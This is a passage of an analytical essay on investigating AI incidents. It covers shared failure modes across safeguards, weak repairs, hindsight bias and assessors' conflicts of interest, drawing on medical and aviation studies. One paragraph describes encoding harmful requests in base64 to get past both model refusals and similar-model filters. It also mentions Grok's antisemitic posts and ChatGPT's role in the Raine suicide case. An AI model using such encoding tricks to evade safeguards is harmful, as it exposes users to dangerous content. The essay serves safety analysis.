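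At the failure rates given earlier, one dangerous request in 2,000 gets past all three of the shop's safeguards if they fail independently. Now suppose all three rely on the same list of dangerous substances. The developer used it to train the model to refuse, the supplier built the filter from it, and the employee has a printed copy. One dangerous request in 1,000 involves a substance that isn't on the list, and all three safeguards miss it.

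| | Independent failures only | With the gap in the list |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training fails | 10% | 10.1% |
| Filter fails | 50% | 50.05% |
| Employee fails | 1% | 1.1% |
| All three fail | 0.05% | 0.15% |

Testing each safeguard separately would barely reveal the change, but the number of dangerous replies reaching customers has tripled. The gap in the list caused two-thirds of those replies.

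An assessor investigating one of these incidents could correctly give all three safeguards a high rating and still overlook the list. To avoid this, the assessor should check whether the failed safeguards share any data, model, supplier or instructions, and add whatever they share to the suspects. Replaying the incident with a corrected list would then show whether the original list was the common cause.

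Safeguards that use the same kind of model could fail for the same reason. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites research in which some models obeyed harmful requests they would normally refuse, because researchers had written them in base64, a code that makes text look like random characters. If a filter runs on a similar model, requests written this way may get past both the filter and the model's own refusals.

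Extra safeguards don't help much if they share the same weakness, and they can introduce new weaknesses. Leveson describes an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its control software. All the software problems found in flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, which engineers had added to protect against software errors. *Beyond Normal Accidents* (2026) argues that removing a hazard, or making it less likely by other means, is more effective than redundancy. The shop could do this by having its chatbot refer every question about mixing chemicals to the manufacturer.

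### Whether ratings lead to the wrong repairs

Peerally and colleagues describe a hospital where a patient received the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. Investigators found that two lenses had been in the operating room and that the double check had failed. The hospital's plan included a protocol that stressed the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon there chose the wrong lens for another patient.

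The investigators identified two causes, the second lens and the failed check. But none of the measures that Peerally and colleagues mention would have kept the second lens out of the room. The problem was the choice of measures, which a longer list of causes would not necessarily have improved.

Weak repairs are common in healthcare. Peerally and colleagues report that investigators often settle for measures such as reminders, and that hospitals carry out only an estimated 45% to 70% of the planned actions. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* cites a study in which training and reinforcing existing policies were the most common results of root cause analyses. Adding another line to the system prompt is a similarly weak repair for an AI developer.

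Cook doubts that repairs aimed at the last steps before an accident do much good. The pattern of hidden faults in a hospital keeps changing, so an identical accident is already very unlikely, and each new precaution makes the system more complicated. New precautions complicate AI systems too, but an identical failure is much more likely in software, because thousands of customers may use the same model and filter until someone changes them. Repairing the exact defect is therefore more valuable than in a hospital.

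Leveson's 2026 paper distinguishes the events in an accident, the conditions that led to them, and systemic factors such as production pressure or poor control over changes. Fixing systemic factors prevents the widest range of accidents but takes longer, and the retailer can't leave its filter broken while it reorganises the department that maintains the list. A causality rating, preferably with a replay, can show that updating the list today is worthwhile. The retailer then has to find out why the list became outdated to prevent the same thing from happening again soon.

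Scales can misdirect repairs if investigators score only one suspect, treat the scores as a ranking, or end the investigation once they have a rating. Using a scale requires none of these, so the conclusion that scales misdirect repairs is too strong.

### Hindsight bias

An assessor with several suspects also has several chances to decide that someone should have known better. People who know that an event ended badly tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. Cook considers this hindsight bias the main obstacle to accident investigation.

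Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski tested how hindsight affects judgements about a missing safeguard in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995). Participants considered whether a city should pay someone to watch a drawbridge in winter and raise it if a flood threatened. One group decided in advance, and 24% thought a flood was likely enough to justify the expense. Another group learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them found the city negligent. A third group received instructions designed to counteract hindsight, but its answers did not differ significantly from the second group's.

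The severity of the harm has a similar effect. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan and colleagues, 112 anaesthetists judged the care in cases with two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of ratings that called the care appropriate by an average of 31 percentage points.

For AI incidents, this bias can distort judgements about whether a safeguard was inadequate more than judgements about whether its failure caused the harm. Replaying the retailer's leak produces the same leak rates whatever the investigator knows. But an investigator who knows that the man drove to the woman's house may decide too quickly that any competent company would have updated the list daily.

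A warning about hindsight made little difference in the drawbridge experiment, so hiding the outcome is safer. The investigator could mix the dangerous reply with 50 similar replies that harmed nobody, and ask people who don't know about the incident to mark the ones a good filter should block. This is easier with chat logs than with hospital records, which often reveal what happened to the patient.

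### The assessor's interests

Choosing among several causes also lets assessors favour the one that suits them. Reason observes that managers benefit from separating an employee's mistake from any institutional responsibility. Leveson wrote in 2004 that investigators who want to assign blame often stop once they find someone suitable to blame. According to Peerally and colleagues, a hospital's own team may stop at a cause of "mutual convenience" that leaves out anything the hospital can't or won't change.

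An AI developer benefits if an incident is blamed on the user's misuse or on a small part that it has already fixed. A family that sues does better if the cause is a deliberate decision by the company's managers. The business that deployed the system may prefer to blame its supplier. Any of these explanations can still be true. xAI may be right that three lines in a prompt caused Grok's antisemitic posts, but readers have more reason to want the test results because xAI benefits from that explanation.

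Peerally and colleagues describe another difficulty, which they call the problem of many hands. Equipment suppliers may contribute to an accident in a hospital, but the hospital has no authority over them, so its investigators tend to propose changes to the hospital instead. Similarly, the shop can adjust its chatbot's filter and instruct the employee, but only the developer can retrain the model. If the shop's investigator lists only what the shop can change, the list of suspected causes will omit the model's training.

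Clinical trials address conflicts of interest by collecting judgements from both the investigator and the sponsor. The investigator is the doctor who runs the trial at a particular site and knows the patient. The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, has data from every site. Under EU clinical trial rules, the sponsor may not downgrade the investigator's assessment of whether the drug caused a reaction. If the sponsor disagrees, the report must include both opinions. The international electronic format for these reports can store several assessments of the same drug and event, along with who made each one and the method they used.

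American rules give the sponsor more power. Since 2011, the sponsor has decided whether the evidence of causation is strong enough to require an urgent report to the FDA, although the investigator must still give an opinion. The FDA wanted fewer reports of events the drug had probably not caused, but the rules leave the final decision to a company with an interest in the answer.

The developer of an AI system resembles the sponsor, because it has the model and the records from all its customers. The business that deployed the system, or an outside evaluator with access to the logs, could act as the investigator. For hospitals, Mui and colleagues recommend a review body operationally independent of AI developers and vendors, with the authority to assign repairs. The enrolling doctors' higher scores in the RUCAM study suggest that a second assessor may also be biased.

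Two biased assessments are still more useful than one if both assessors publish their answers to each question. In the Raine case, OpenAI and the family could probably agree that Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT came before his death and that the logs record them. They would disagree about whether his earlier suicidal thoughts and his medicine could explain his death without ChatGPT. Publishing only the total scores would hide that disagreement, which a court or regulator needs to know about to decide what further evidence to obtain.
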